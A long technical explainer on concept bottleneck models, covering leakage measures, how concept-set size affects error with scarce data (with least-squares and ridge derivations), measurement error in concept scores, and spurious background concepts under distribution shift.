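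A rough calculation shows how much variation among photographs of the same species matters. Suppose there are 512 random directions, and measure distance along each in units of the typical spread between species. A species' distances along its five most extreme directions add up to about 14 units, so a photograph of that species gets a total of about 14 for the right answer. If photographs of one species vary as much as the species do, the highest total among the 199 wrong answers is about 9, so the right species usually has the highest total. If they vary three times as much, the highest wrong total is about 19, and a wrong species usually comes first.

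A low NEC therefore limits leakage only when the label is hard to read from the embedding. If the backbone has already learned the classes, five meaningless numbers per class may be enough. The ImageNet results also suggest this, since the random layer reached 18% with CLIP-RN50 and 41% with a network trained on ImageNet, although the two backbones differ in other ways. Accuracy at a low NEC is informative only when compared with that of a random layer using the same backbone and NEC. On CUB, VLG-CBM beats the random layer by 7 points when it scores 75.79%, and by 35 points with CLIP-RN50, even though it scores only 60.38%.

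Even the gain over a random layer may include some leakage. The training labels for VLG-CBM, like those of Shi and colleagues, come from an object detector that searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for its class. If a bird has a blue head but the list for its species doesn't include one, the blue head is labelled absent. The concept layer can therefore match its training labels better by recognising the species, as it can with the usual labels for CUB.

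### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure of leakage compares accuracies. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, or zero if it is no higher. The result depends heavily on which concept labels are treated as true. Saralajew and colleagues measured 72.6% accuracy for a joint CBM on CUB, but obtained only 37.5% from the annotations of individual photographs, which suggests leakage of about 35 points. The usual training labels, however, give each species a unique list of concepts, so a predictor given those labels could always name the species, and the same model would have zero leakage.

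Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure information instead of accuracy. If y is the label, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted scores, leakage is

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the quantities after the bar are known. In the task with three facts, knowing two of them determines the label half the time. Otherwise both labels are equally likely, so H(y | c) is half a bit. If the scores also reveal the third fact, no uncertainty remains, and the leakage is half a bit.

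Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on those concepts plus the predicted scores, then comparing how well they predict the label. In tests on artificial data, the estimates fell as the researchers reduced the leakage in nearly all set-ups, but some were negative, though true leakage cannot be. Small differences between two models' estimates may therefore not reflect a real difference in leakage.

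Their estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, and they suggest that a narrow bottleneck allows more leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a similar hypothesis, that too small a bottleneck makes concepts carry extra information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that with random planes, leakage grew with the number of concepts. Both can be right, because every added score is another channel through which information can leak, but only a relevant concept also explains part of the label, which leaves less to leak.

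*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage with two scores. Concepts-task leakage compares how much each predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the concept's true value reveals. Interconcept leakage makes the same comparison for what concepts reveal about each other. The paper reports that these scores are better than earlier measures at predicting how models behave when people correct their concepts.

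A low leakage score can still be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed concepts-task leakage for four kinds of model, each trained once. The score was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM and 0.098 for a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector rather than a single number. A model called ECBM had the lowest score, 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

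Saralajew and colleagues tested for this kind of detour directly by trying to reproduce a CEM's species predictions from its visible concept scores. The CEM was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a linear classifier on those scores. They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, about twice as much as when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the scores would have shown a user almost nothing about why.

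### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers treat it as a defect. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, since annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. The designer must then accept poor accuracy or let the model use information that the concepts don't express.

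Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the representation keeps all the information about the label that the named concepts miss. Localisation means that the information a concept carries about the label sits in the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects that concept, so that corrections have their intended effect. To encourage both, training adds a penalty for wrong predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value.

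The main example uses 22 of CUB's usual 112 concepts. A hybrid model received 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concept scores, so it wasn't a strict bottleneck. It identified the species 73.31% of the time, compared with 47.61% for a CBM trained independently on the same 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the CBM, and it improved when human corrections were simulated. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point. Without the added penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

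Espinosa Zarlenga argues from this evidence that the hybrid model uses the concepts much as the strict one does, and that critics who call it less interpretable should make that claim testable. A partial explanation is still useful. A strict CBM with 22 concepts can't fully explain the species either, and it is much less accurate.

However, the comparison of weights leaves out the hybrid model's 500 unnamed inputs, whose many small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The overlap shows that the concepts keep their relative importance, but not how much of each decision they account for. The gap of 26 points between the two models suggests that the unnamed inputs decide many cases. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the legitimate worry that leaked information includes accidental patterns in the training data, on the grounds that this worry applies to all deep networks. A designer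 who chose a CBM to keep such patterns out may find that unsatisfying.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that benign leakage doesn't make corrections safe. Correcting a concept can make predictions worse by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The original argument partly allowed for this, since the conditions were presented as necessary and came with the caveat that corrections also depend on how the head uses its inputs.

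Correcting a concept score by hand can make the prediction worse, because the head has learned to combine the scores with unnamed information in a way that accounts for the scorer's usual mistakes. Suppose a scorer tends to miss crests in photographs taken from below, and the head has learned to compensate using unnamed information about the camera angle. If a person marks the crest as present, the head counts it twice and may choose a species with a larger crest.

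Verghese and colleagues measured how often correcting concepts increases a model's error on CUB. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model's error was at some point higher than before any correction. This matters because few people will check all 50 concepts. The increases were mostly small, and they were more common when the listed concepts explained less of the label.

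Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that worsens the prediction, cut the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and made the worst stages much less harmful. Accuracy was 77.94% with neither penalty, 78.21% with only the first and 78.11% with both, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference between the models.

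## Why can a larger concept set hurt when training data are scarce?

An extra concept can't make the best possible linear head worse, but training has to estimate the weights from examples, and each extra weight can fit an accident of the training set instead of a real pattern. If white wing bars are slightly more common by chance among the cardinals in a small set of photographs, the head will learn to give them positive weight for "cardinal". Such accidents nearly cancel out over ten thousand photographs, but with only sixty they can reduce accuracy by more than the new concept improves it.

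### The cost of one more weight

The cost has an exact formula when the head is an ordinary least-squares regression on K concept scores. Suppose that the embedding is isotropic, as before, and normally distributed (Gaussian). The target is a weighted sum of those entries plus noise of variance σ². The best head on the K scores explains part of the target and leaves a remainder r:

y = v · s + r

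Here s holds the K scores, v holds the best weights for them, and the remainder r contains the noise and the misspecification. If the misspecification has variance ε(K), r has variance σ² + ε(K). Because all the variables are Gaussian, r is independent of the scores.

The expected error on a new example then follows in four steps:

1. Replace the K scores by K independent combinations of them, each with variance 1. A linear head can undo this mixing, so its predictions don't change.
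2. Put the scores of the n training examples into a table S with n rows and K columns. Least squares gives the weights v̂ = v + (SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀr, where r now lists the remainders of all n examples. The second term is the mistake, and it comes from chance correlations between the scores and the remainders.
3. On a new example, the prediction misses the new remainder and is also off by (v̂ − v) · s. These two errors are independent, so the expected squared error is σ² + ε(K) plus the expected squared length of v̂ − v.
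4. That squared length averages σ² + ε(K) times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (SᵀS)⁻¹. Each entry is one divided by the squared length of a column of S, after removing whatever the other K − 1 columns can reproduce. The removal leaves n − K + 1 dimensions, so the squared length is a sum of that many squared standard normal variables. Its reciprocal averages 1/(n − K − 1), and the K entries add up to K/(n − K − 1).

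Adding the two parts gives

expected error = (σ² + ε(K)) × (n − 1)/(n − K − 1), for K up to n − 2

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) states the same result and credits it to *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (Breiman and Freedman, 1983). The version here leaves out the head's constant, which has about the same effect as one more weight. The result holds even if the concept scores are strongly correlated, as long as they and the remainder are jointly Gaussian, because step 1 removes the correlations.

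The first factor falls as concepts are added, and the second rises. Comparing the formula at K and K + 1 shows that a new concept lowers the expected error only if it explains more than 1/(n − K − 1) of the remaining unexplained variance, including noise. For a model with 30 concepts, this threshold is 3.4% with 60 examples and 0.18% with 600. The same concept, scored the same way, can therefore lower the expected error with 600 examples but raise it with 60.

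### Sixty examples and six hundred

The table uses the target from the earlier section, in which every ten concepts halve what is left to explain, so ε(K) = 2^(−K/10), with a noise variance of 0.1. The second-column entries for K < 60 and the whole third column come from the formula above. The remaining second-column entries come from a formula for larger K, given further down.

| Vocabulary size (K) | Expected error, n = 60 | Expected error, n = 600 |
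|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.529 | 0.362 |
| 30 | 0.458 | 0.237 |
| 40 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 50 | 0.860 | 0.143 |
| 60 | infinite | 0.128 |
| 80 | 0.681 | 0.120 |
| 90 | 0.646 | 0.120 |
| 200 | 0.843 | 0.150 |

With 60 training examples, the best size is 32 concepts. Going from 30 to 50 concepts reduces the misspecification from 0.125 to 0.031, yet the error nearly doubles. With 600 examples, the best size is 84, and 80 and 90 concepts give the same error to three decimals. Using 200 concepts raises the error only to 0.150, although the last hundred or so explain almost nothing.

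With 6,000 examples, the best size would be 120. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds a few dozen concepts to the best list, while the ratio of concepts to examples falls from 53% to 14% to 2%. This agrees with Breiman and Freedman's main result, that the best number of inputs is a small fraction of the number of data points. These numbers depend on the halving assumption, and the best sizes would be larger if later concepts explained more.

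The example also shows why results from large datasets can mislead a designer with little data. Gong and colleagues' curve levelled off only near 300 concepts, but it is an average over three datasets, two of which have standard training sets of 50,000 images.

### More concepts than examples

The formula fails when the number of concepts, K, is close to the number of training examples, n. When the two are equal, exactly one set of weights lets the head reproduce every training label, including the noise. Those weights are often huge because the head has to fit the noise partly with combinations of concepts that hardly vary in the training set. The expected error is infinite for K between n − 1 and n + 1.

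Beyond that point, many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly, and the usual solver picks the smallest set. Belkin and colleagues proved that the error is then

‖v‖² (1 − n/K) + (σ² + ε(K)) (1 + n/(K − n − 1)), for K of at least n + 2

where ‖v‖² is the variance that the concepts can express. The first term is new. It arises because n examples determine only n directions among the K weights, and the solver sets the rest to zero. The second term shrinks as K grows, since the head can spread the noise thinly over many weights.

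As K grows, the error therefore falls, rises to a peak near K = n and falls again, a pattern called double descent. It became famous through neural networks, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to three decades before that and reproduces it with a linear model.

Whether the second descent is useful depends on the order in which concepts are added. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this with 100 features, 40 examples, a signal of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.04. If features are added in random order, their formula gives an error of 1.04 with no features and 0.67 with all 100, the lowest point of the curve. If the most useful features are added first, with squared weights that fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the error is about 0.12 with 14 features but still 0.67 with all 100.

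A designer who can't tell good concepts from bad may thus do best with far more concepts than examples, but one who can rank them does better with a short list. The table shows the same pattern for the halving target. With 60 examples, the second descent reaches about 0.65 near 90 concepts and never falls to the 0.46 reached in the first descent.

### Theorem 1 of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, applied this kind of analysis to concept bottleneck models. They compare a bottleneck with K concepts to a linear probe on the whole embedding, which has d entries. The embedding is isotropic, the labels are noiseless, and n is at most d. If R_b is the probe's expected error, their Theorem 1 gives the bottleneck's error as

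R_C = [1 − n(d − K)/((d + 2)(d − 1))] R_b + n [1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1))] ε

The first term is smaller than the probe's error, and it shrinks as K decreases. The second term is the penalty for misspecification. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that a designer should look for the smallest set of concepts that keeps ε close to zero. A concept that doesn't reduce ε, because it repeats other concepts or is unrelated to the label, only raises the error. They recommend dropping weak concepts more readily when there are few examples.

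The proof has a gap. If X holds the training embeddings, one per column, C holds the concept directions, and Y holds the labels, then the concept scores are CX and the head's least-squares weights are Y(CX)†, where † marks the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. The proof replaces (CX)† with X†C†. This step is valid for ordinary inverses, but for pseudoinverses it requires special conditions, which usually fail when C discards part of the embedding.

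A case with d = 2 shows the difference. The embedding has entries z₁ and z₂, the target is z₁, and the only concept measures z₁. Give the head a single noiseless example. The score equals the label, so the head learns a weight of 1, which is right for every future input. Its error is zero. In the theorem's formula, R_b is 1/2 and ε is 0, and the result is

(1 − 1/4) × 1/2 = 3/8

The 3/8 is the squared error, averaged over random examples, of a different procedure, which fits a model on the full embedding and then projects its weights onto the concepts. The theorem's formula describes this procedure. Suppose the training example is z = (1, 1), with label 1. This example doesn't show which entry matters, so the smallest weights that fit it are 1/2 for each entry. Projecting these weights onto the concept's direction keeps the first and drops the second, which leaves a weight of 1/2 where the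 right answer is 1. A CBM's head needs fewer examples because it is never fitted on the full embedding.

The formula can greatly overestimate the head's error. For example, with an embedding of 512 entries, 20 concepts that express the target completely, and 60 noiseless examples, it gives an error of 0.78 times the target's variance, not much better than the probe's 0.88. But the 60 examples give 60 exact equations for the head's 20 weights, so its actual error is zero. The theorem can also underestimate the error. When n equals d, it gives an error of exactly ε, whereas a head on 256 concepts would have about twice that.

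The gap predates the work on concepts. *Transfer Learning with Kernel Methods* (2022), which Ruiz Luyten co-wrote, contains the same formula and the same replacement in its proof. It uses the outputs of a model trained on another task instead of concepts.

The corrected formulas still support the practical lesson, and more strongly than before. Misspecification raises the error. For a given ε, a larger number of concepts K also raises it, as long as K stays below the number of examples n and there is some noise or misspecification for the head to overfit. With no noise and ε = 0, K has no effect until it exceeds n, after which the error grows as 1 − n/K.

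The corrected formula changes one part of the interpretation, however. In Theorem 1, the factor in front of ε rises from 0 towards 1 as the number of examples grows, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar infer that misspecification matters more with more data. In the corrected formula, when K is below n, the factor falls towards 1 from above. Misspecification dominates in large samples because its term remains while the others shrink towards zero.

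The corrected formulas also predict when a bottleneck should do worse than the probe. For the halving target with noise of 0.1 and a 512-entry embedding, the probe's error with 60 examples is 0.996, more than twice that of a 30-concept head. The two errors are equal at about 900 examples. Beyond that, misspecification adds more error to the 30-concept head than the extra weights add to the probe. An 80-concept head would have lower error than the probe until about 11,600 examples.

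### What happened on real images

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10. They asked GPT-4 for 20 visual concepts for each of the ten classes, such as "webbed feet" for frogs and "mud flaps" for trucks, and filtered these to sets of 20, 30 and 50. CLIP scored each image on the concepts, and an unpenalised least-squares regression predicted the class from these scores. They trained the regression on nine amounts of data, from 40 to 10,000 images, with ten random seeds for each, and tested it on all 10,000 test images.

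The smaller sets did better with few training images and the larger ones with many, with the crossover between about 100 and 200 images. The paper attaches these thresholds to "concept sizes", but no set had more than 50 concepts, so they must refer to images. That range is plausible under the corrected formula. With 100 images, estimating the weights inflates the error by a factor of 1.25 for 20 concepts and 2.02 for 50. With 200 images, the factors are 1.11 and 1.34. A crossover in this range would mean that the 30 additional concepts removed between 17% and 38% of the unexplained variance. At 10,000 images the factors differ by only 0.3%, so almost any useful concept reduces the error overall.

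This is the most direct evidence that a larger vocabulary can hurt when data are scarce, because the models used the same backbone and the same training method for the head, and the smaller concept sets were subsets of the larger ones. But the filter chose concepts by their error on splits of CIFAR-10's training set, which has 50,000 labelled images, so even a head trained on 40 images used concepts chosen with far more labels. Someone with only 40 labels would have to choose concepts another way, and might choose worse ones.

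The head also had no penalty on its weights. With 40 images, the sets of 30 and 50 concepts are both close to the peak at K = n, so some of the harm at the smallest training set sizes comes from the solver.

A second group of experiments compared one bottleneck with the linear probe on CUB, Food-101 and the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). Food-101 has 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes, and DTD has 5,640 images in 47 classes such as "striped". Each test used the same number of images from every class, with five random seeds. On all three datasets, the bottleneck was more accurate with fewer than about ten images per class, and the probe was more accurate with more. In line with the theory, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar attribute the reversal to the probe having more weights to learn but losing no information.

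These experiments compare a bottleneck with no bottleneck and don't vary the number of concepts. They support the general argument about the number of inputs but can't show that 20 concepts would beat 50 on birds. The paper also describes the results as trends and gives no accuracy figures in the text.

The probe may also have been at a particular disadvantage. CLIP's embedding here has 512 entries, and a least-squares head fits each class total on the training images from all classes. An unpenalised probe would therefore do worst with about 512 training images in total. That is 2.6 images per class on CUB, 5 on Food-101 and 11 on DTD, in or near the range where the bottleneck beat the probe on each dataset. The description of these tests doesn't mention a penalty for the probe. If the probe had none, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, a well-penalised one might have closed part of the gap. The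 probe would still overtake the bottleneck with more data, because that depends on what the concepts leave out.

### Errors in the concept scores

So far we have assumed that the concept scores are exact. In practice a scorer makes mistakes, and training the head on more examples doesn't correct them. Epidemiologists often face this problem when they estimate the effect of something like diet from unreliable measurements.

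With a single input the result is simple. If the true score has variance σ_X² and the scorer adds random error of variance σ_e², the fitted weight shrinks by the factor

ρ = σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_e²)

as *Reflection on modern methods*, an epidemiology tutorial, sets out. A scorer whose errors vary as much as the concept itself halves the weight.

With several concepts, the error in one score also changes the weights of the others. The factor then depends on how much the true score still varies once the other concepts are known, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes as conditioning on the other inputs. If the other concepts largely predict the true score, little independent variation remains, and even a modest error can outweigh it.

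Suppose that "raised crest" alone determines the target, with a true weight of 1, and that "thick beak" has no effect. Both scores have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The scorer measures the beak exactly and the crest with an error of variance 0.36. The beak score leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the crest's variance unexplained, so the crest's weight is multiplied by a factor of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.5. The beak gets a weight of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, because it helps predict the true crest score, which the scorer measures with error. A person reading the model's explanation would wrongly conclude that beak thickness affects the target.

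The distortion can also hide a real effect from the explanation. If the beak's true weight were −0.4, its fitted weight would be zero. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that the bias can take any direction when there are several inputs. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists the belief that measurement error only weakens effects among the common mistakes in its field.

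Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply this analysis to concept bottlenecks and warn that a very noisy score distorts all the other weights. It actually distorts only the weights of concepts that help to predict the noisy one, so a concept unrelated to the crest would keep its correct weight. In a list of 200 visual features of birds, though, few concepts are unrelated to all the others. Their formula for the shrinkage factor uses the noisy concept's full variance, which is right for a single input but understates the shrinkage when the concepts are correlated. In the example, it would give 0.74 instead of the correct 0.5.

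These distorted weights are still the best ones for predicting the label from the faulty scores, as long as the scorer makes the same kinds of mistakes when the model is used. But the model loses information. In the example, the faulty scores leave 18% of the target's variance unexplained, whereas an exact crest score would leave none. This loss affects the head in the same way as misspecification.

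Adding overlapping concepts can therefore make the predictions more accurate but the explanation less accurate. If the beak's correlation with the crest were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the beak would be a better substitute, and the unexplained share would fall from 18% to 8%. But the crest's weight would drop to 0.21 and the beak's would rise to 0.75.

The calculation assumes that the scorer's errors are random and unrelated to anything else, but CLIP's errors aren't, as the earlier example of the "tail" score for cats shows. Such errors have no simple formula. The calculation also gives only the approximate size of the shrinkage for logistic regression, a common way of training heads on class labels.

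Scarce data and faulty scores often occur together. *Transfer Learning with Kernel Methods* reports an experiment on cancer drugs in which predicted gene activity serves as the concepts. One model predicted how strongly a drug would switch each of several hundred genes on or off in a type of cancer cell, and a second model used those predictions to estimate how well the drug would kill the cells. As the number of predicted genes increased, the estimates kept improving for drugs that the first model had seen in training but began to get worse for new drugs. The paper's explanation is that some genes don't help with an unfamiliar drug and may only add noise. The second model also had fewer examples for the new drugs (2,685) than for the others (9,726), so scarce data and faulty scores may both have contributed.

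### What a penalty on the weights changes

Hardly anyone needs to fit a head by plain least squares. The commonest remedy is ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. The penalty stops the head from using huge weights to fit small accidents. In the simplest Gaussian setting, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show that the best setting is

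λ = Kσ²/‖v‖²

The penalty should be stronger when there are more weights, more noise or a weaker signal. For a bottleneck, σ² must also include the misspecification. A designer doesn't know the noise or the signal strength, so they have to choose λ by testing several values on held-out examples, which is harder when examples are scarce.

Nakkiran and colleagues also proved a result that seems to contradict the argument for short lists. If the inputs to the head are random directions in an isotropic Gaussian embedding, and the penalty λ is set to its best value for each K, adding directions never raises the expected error. They found much the same in experiments. They trained a classifier on 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, using varying numbers of random nonlinear features. When the penalty was too weak, the error peaked as features were added, but the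 best penalty removed the peak. Convolutional networks behaved similarly, although the best penalty varied with the size of the network.

But the theorem applies to directions that are equally useful on average, whereas a designer's list usually starts with good concepts and continues with worse ones. The next table uses the halving target with 60 examples again, and compares plain least squares with the best ridge penalty for each K. The ridge figures are approximations from the theory of large random matrices.

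| Vocabulary size (K) | Error without a penalty | Error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 60 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The penalty removes the peak and makes the exact number of concepts matter much less, since any number from 30 to 60 now gives an error of 0.40 or less. It also moves the best size from 32 to about 42. A long list is still harmful because ridge regression shrinks all the weights by the same rule, so it can't suppress the 150 useless concepts without also suppressing the useful ones. With 600 examples and 200 concepts, the best penalty only lowers the error from 0.150 to 0.147.

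A designer can also supply knowledge that the training examples lack. Yang and colleagues' LaBo starts training with a weight of one between each concept and the class it was written for, and zero for the other classes, so the head works to some extent before it has seen any images. Each further concept adds another description of the class to the average, and the training data only have to adjust the weights. This probably explains why LaBo's accuracy rises more steeply with the number of concepts when images are few, the opposite of what happens to an unpenalised regression. A large concept set can hurt accuracy in small samples when the head must learn every weight from scratch.

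Designers often lower NEC with penalties that set most weights to exactly zero, and these penalties change which of the three counts determines how much training data the head needs. In standard theory, under favourable conditions, the estimation error of a head trained this way grows in proportion to the number of nonzero weights but only with the logarithm of K. A head with an NEC of 5 on a vocabulary of 1,000 concepts can then need far fewer examples than a dense head on the same vocabulary. One of the conditions is that the useful concepts aren't too strongly correlated with the useless ones. Concept lists from language models often violate it, and with few examples the penalty may then keep the wrong concept from a group of near-synonyms.

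## How can extra concepts make a model fail when the data change?

More training data removes the accidental patterns of a small sample, but it doesn't remove real patterns that are missing where the model is used. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) found that about 75% of the ImageNet photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach and only 15% are underwater. A head trained on these photographs will learn a positive weight for "sandy beach", however many it gets, and that weight won't raise the turtle score of a photograph taken underwater. "Sandy beach" is a spurious concept here because it predicts the label in training only through a correlation that may not hold elsewhere.

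Such concepts are common. Choi and Lim used a sparse autoencoder to list the visual concepts in several image datasets. They tested whether each concept belongs to a class by hiding its part of the image, or showing only that part, and checking how well CLIP still matched the image to the class name. They counted concepts that failed this test but were unusually strong in the class as biases, and found an average of 2.45 per class. They then tested 34 networks trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest on images where both the class's own features and its biases were strong, lower where only the biases were weak, lower again where only the class's own features were weak, and lowest where both were weak. These networks were not CBMs, but the head of a CBM trained on the same images could learn the same correlations.

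### An animal and its background

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. Concept A describes the animal, and its score is y plus normal noise with variance 1. Concept B describes the background. In training its score is 2y plus noise of the same kind, but after the shift it is pure noise. All the noise is independent. The accuracy of a head that uses both concepts follows in three steps:

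1. If a score has mean m for one label and −m for the other, and variance 1, the log odds in favour of +1 are 2m times the score. A therefore contributes 2A and B contributes 4B, so the best head predicts +1 whenever A + 2B is positive.
2. In training, when y = +1, this total has mean 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and variance 1 + 2² = 5. It is positive with probability Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24) = 98.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry the accuracy is the same for y = −1.
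3. After the shift, B adds nothing to the mean but as much noise as before. The total has mean 1 and variance 5, and accuracy falls to Φ(1/√5) = Φ(0.45) = 67.3%.

The table adds a second stable concept, C, with the same strength as A and its own noise.

| Concepts | Head's total | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| B | B | 97.7% | 50.0% |
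| A and B | A + 2B | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| A and C | A + C | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| A, B and C | A + 2B + C | 99.3% | 79.3% |

Which concepts the model uses matters more than how many. The two sets of size two differ by 25 points after the shift, and the set of three falls between them. But a larger set is more likely to include a spurious concept. If 2% of the candidates are spurious, a random set of ten concepts includes at least one spurious concept 18% of the time, and a random set of a hundred does so 87% of the time.

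Designers seldom choose concepts at random, though. If they choose by accuracy on data like the training data, they pick B first. The best sets of one, two and three concepts by this measure score 50.0%, 67.3% and 79.3% after the shift, so the smallest set is the least robust. A small set protects the model only if the designer or the selection method uses some information about what will change.

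B gets so much weight because A is noisy, just as noise in the crest score increased the beak's weight in the earlier example. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) derives the same effect for features that don't cause the label. Scoring A more accurately therefore helps. If the noise in A had variance 1/4 instead of 1, the head would give A twice the weight of B, and accuracy after the shift would be 92.1% instead of 67.3%.

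The same paper tested the reverse on text, by adding noise to the words that people had not marked as reasons for the label. In one test, accuracy fell by about 10% on the original kind of text but rose by 1.5% on other kinds. In another, it fell on both, though less on the other kinds. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a similar reversal in a simulated study of lung cancer risk. An unrestricted model had lower error on data like its training data, but a model restricted by causal knowledge had lower error once the correlations among the inputs changed.

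### Theorem 2 of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar connect this problem to the geometry of the embedding. Their example is a set of photographs in which dogs are mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors. The setting is a confounder, which in their model influences both the input and the label. They represent each confounder by a direction q in CLIP's embedding space, just as a concept has a direction c. Their Theorem 2 concerns a head that uses a single concept and doesn't observe the confounders:

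‖bias‖ ∝ ‖(c · q₁, …, c · q_k)‖

The bias is the average error in the concept's fitted weight. According to the theorem, the bias is zero only if the concept is perpendicular to every confounder. The proof assumes that all relations are linear and all variables are Gaussian.

With one confounder the reason is easy to see. Let s be the concept's score and u the confounder's, each with variance 1, and suppose that

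y = βs + γu + noise

If the two scores have correlation ρ, then u equals ρs plus a part uncorrelated with s. Substituting this into the first equation gives a fitted weight of β + γρ, so the bias is γρ. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 gives a weight of 1.4, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.05. The inflated weight is the best one for predicting the training labels from s alone, but it becomes wrong when the confounder is no longer correlated with the concept.

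The theorem replaces ρ with c · q. For directions of length one this is correct if the embedding is isotropic, which the statement of the theorem doesn't mention. A confounded dataset is unlikely to meet that condition. If most of the dogs are outdoors, the scores for "floppy ears" and "outdoor" rise and fall together in the training photographs, even if the two phrases have perpendicular directions. A small cosine similarity between a concept and a background term is therefore a useful warning test but no guarantee. (With several confounders, biases in opposite directions can also cancel, so the bias can be zero without the concept being perpendicular to all of them.)

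Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that a handful of concepts unrelated to the confounders should greatly reduce the bias. For their tests on cats and dogs, they made sure by hand that none of the 25 candidate concepts described the surroundings. All were features or habits of the animals, such as "curly tail" and "compact paws". The concepts' similarity to "indoor" and "outdoor" averaged 0.80, compared with 1.65 among the concepts. They had rescaled these similarities, which moves the zero point, so we can't tell from the figures how close the concepts were to perpendicular.

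### Recovering the background from concepts that don't name it

Excluding background concepts by name works less well as the vocabulary grows, because the head can combine concepts. Take an embedding with two entries, the first for the shape of the animal and the second for the background. One concept has the direction (1, 0) and ignores the background completely. Another has the direction (0.96, 0.28), so it is almost entirely about shape. Yet

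(second score − 0.96 × first score) / 0.28 = background

A head with both concepts can therefore use the background as freely as a linear probe can, although neither concept is about it.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. Once the concept directions span the embedding space, a weighted sum of the concept scores can reproduce any direction in it, including any spurious one, just as random words can reproduce a linear probe. If the background predicts the label in training, fitting the head will find the weighted sum that reproduces the background direction. A smaller vocabulary recovers only the part of that direction that lies in its span.

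A ridge penalty limits the damage because it discourages large weights, and the head needs weights of about 3.6 and −3.4 to read the background from these two concepts. But as more concepts with slight overlaps are added, the head can spread the same sum over many small weights, which the penalty discourages less. Theorem 2 can't be used to detect this because it applies to one concept at a time.

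### When the set leaves out too much

The argument so far favours short lists of stable concepts. A list can also be too short to contain them, as Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, point out. They distinguish low-level shifts, such as noise or blur, which shouldn't change the concepts in a picture, from concept-level shifts, such as a new background, which change some concepts but not the correct label. A CBM can then fail in three ways:

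- **Drifting scores.** Noise or blur changes the concept scores even though the concepts in the picture are the same. A blurred cardinal might get a lower score for "red plumage".
- **A head that no longer fits.** The scores correctly register a new background, but the head's weights still depend on the old one, as with concept B.
- **An incomplete concept set.** No head could work in both settings, because the list lacks the concepts that remain informative.

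Choi and colleagues' explanation makes clear that they call a concept set complete if one mapping from concepts to labels works both before and after the shift. Taken literally, their definition requires only that some head produce the same distribution of predictions in both settings. Any concept set meets that requirement, since a head that always predicts "landbird" never changes its distribution.

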